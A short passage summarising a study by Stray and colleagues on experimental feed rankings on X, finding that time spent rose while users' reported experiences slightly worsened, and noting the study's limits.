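People spent more time on X even though their reported experiences across the platforms became slightly worse. The decline came mainly from two rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have upset people or replaced posts they valued. A platform that judged the changes by time spent on X would have missed the decline, and so would researchers who measured only political hostility. The study measured time spent instead of retention,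 and five rankings are too few to estimate a trial-level association between either measure and users' welfare.
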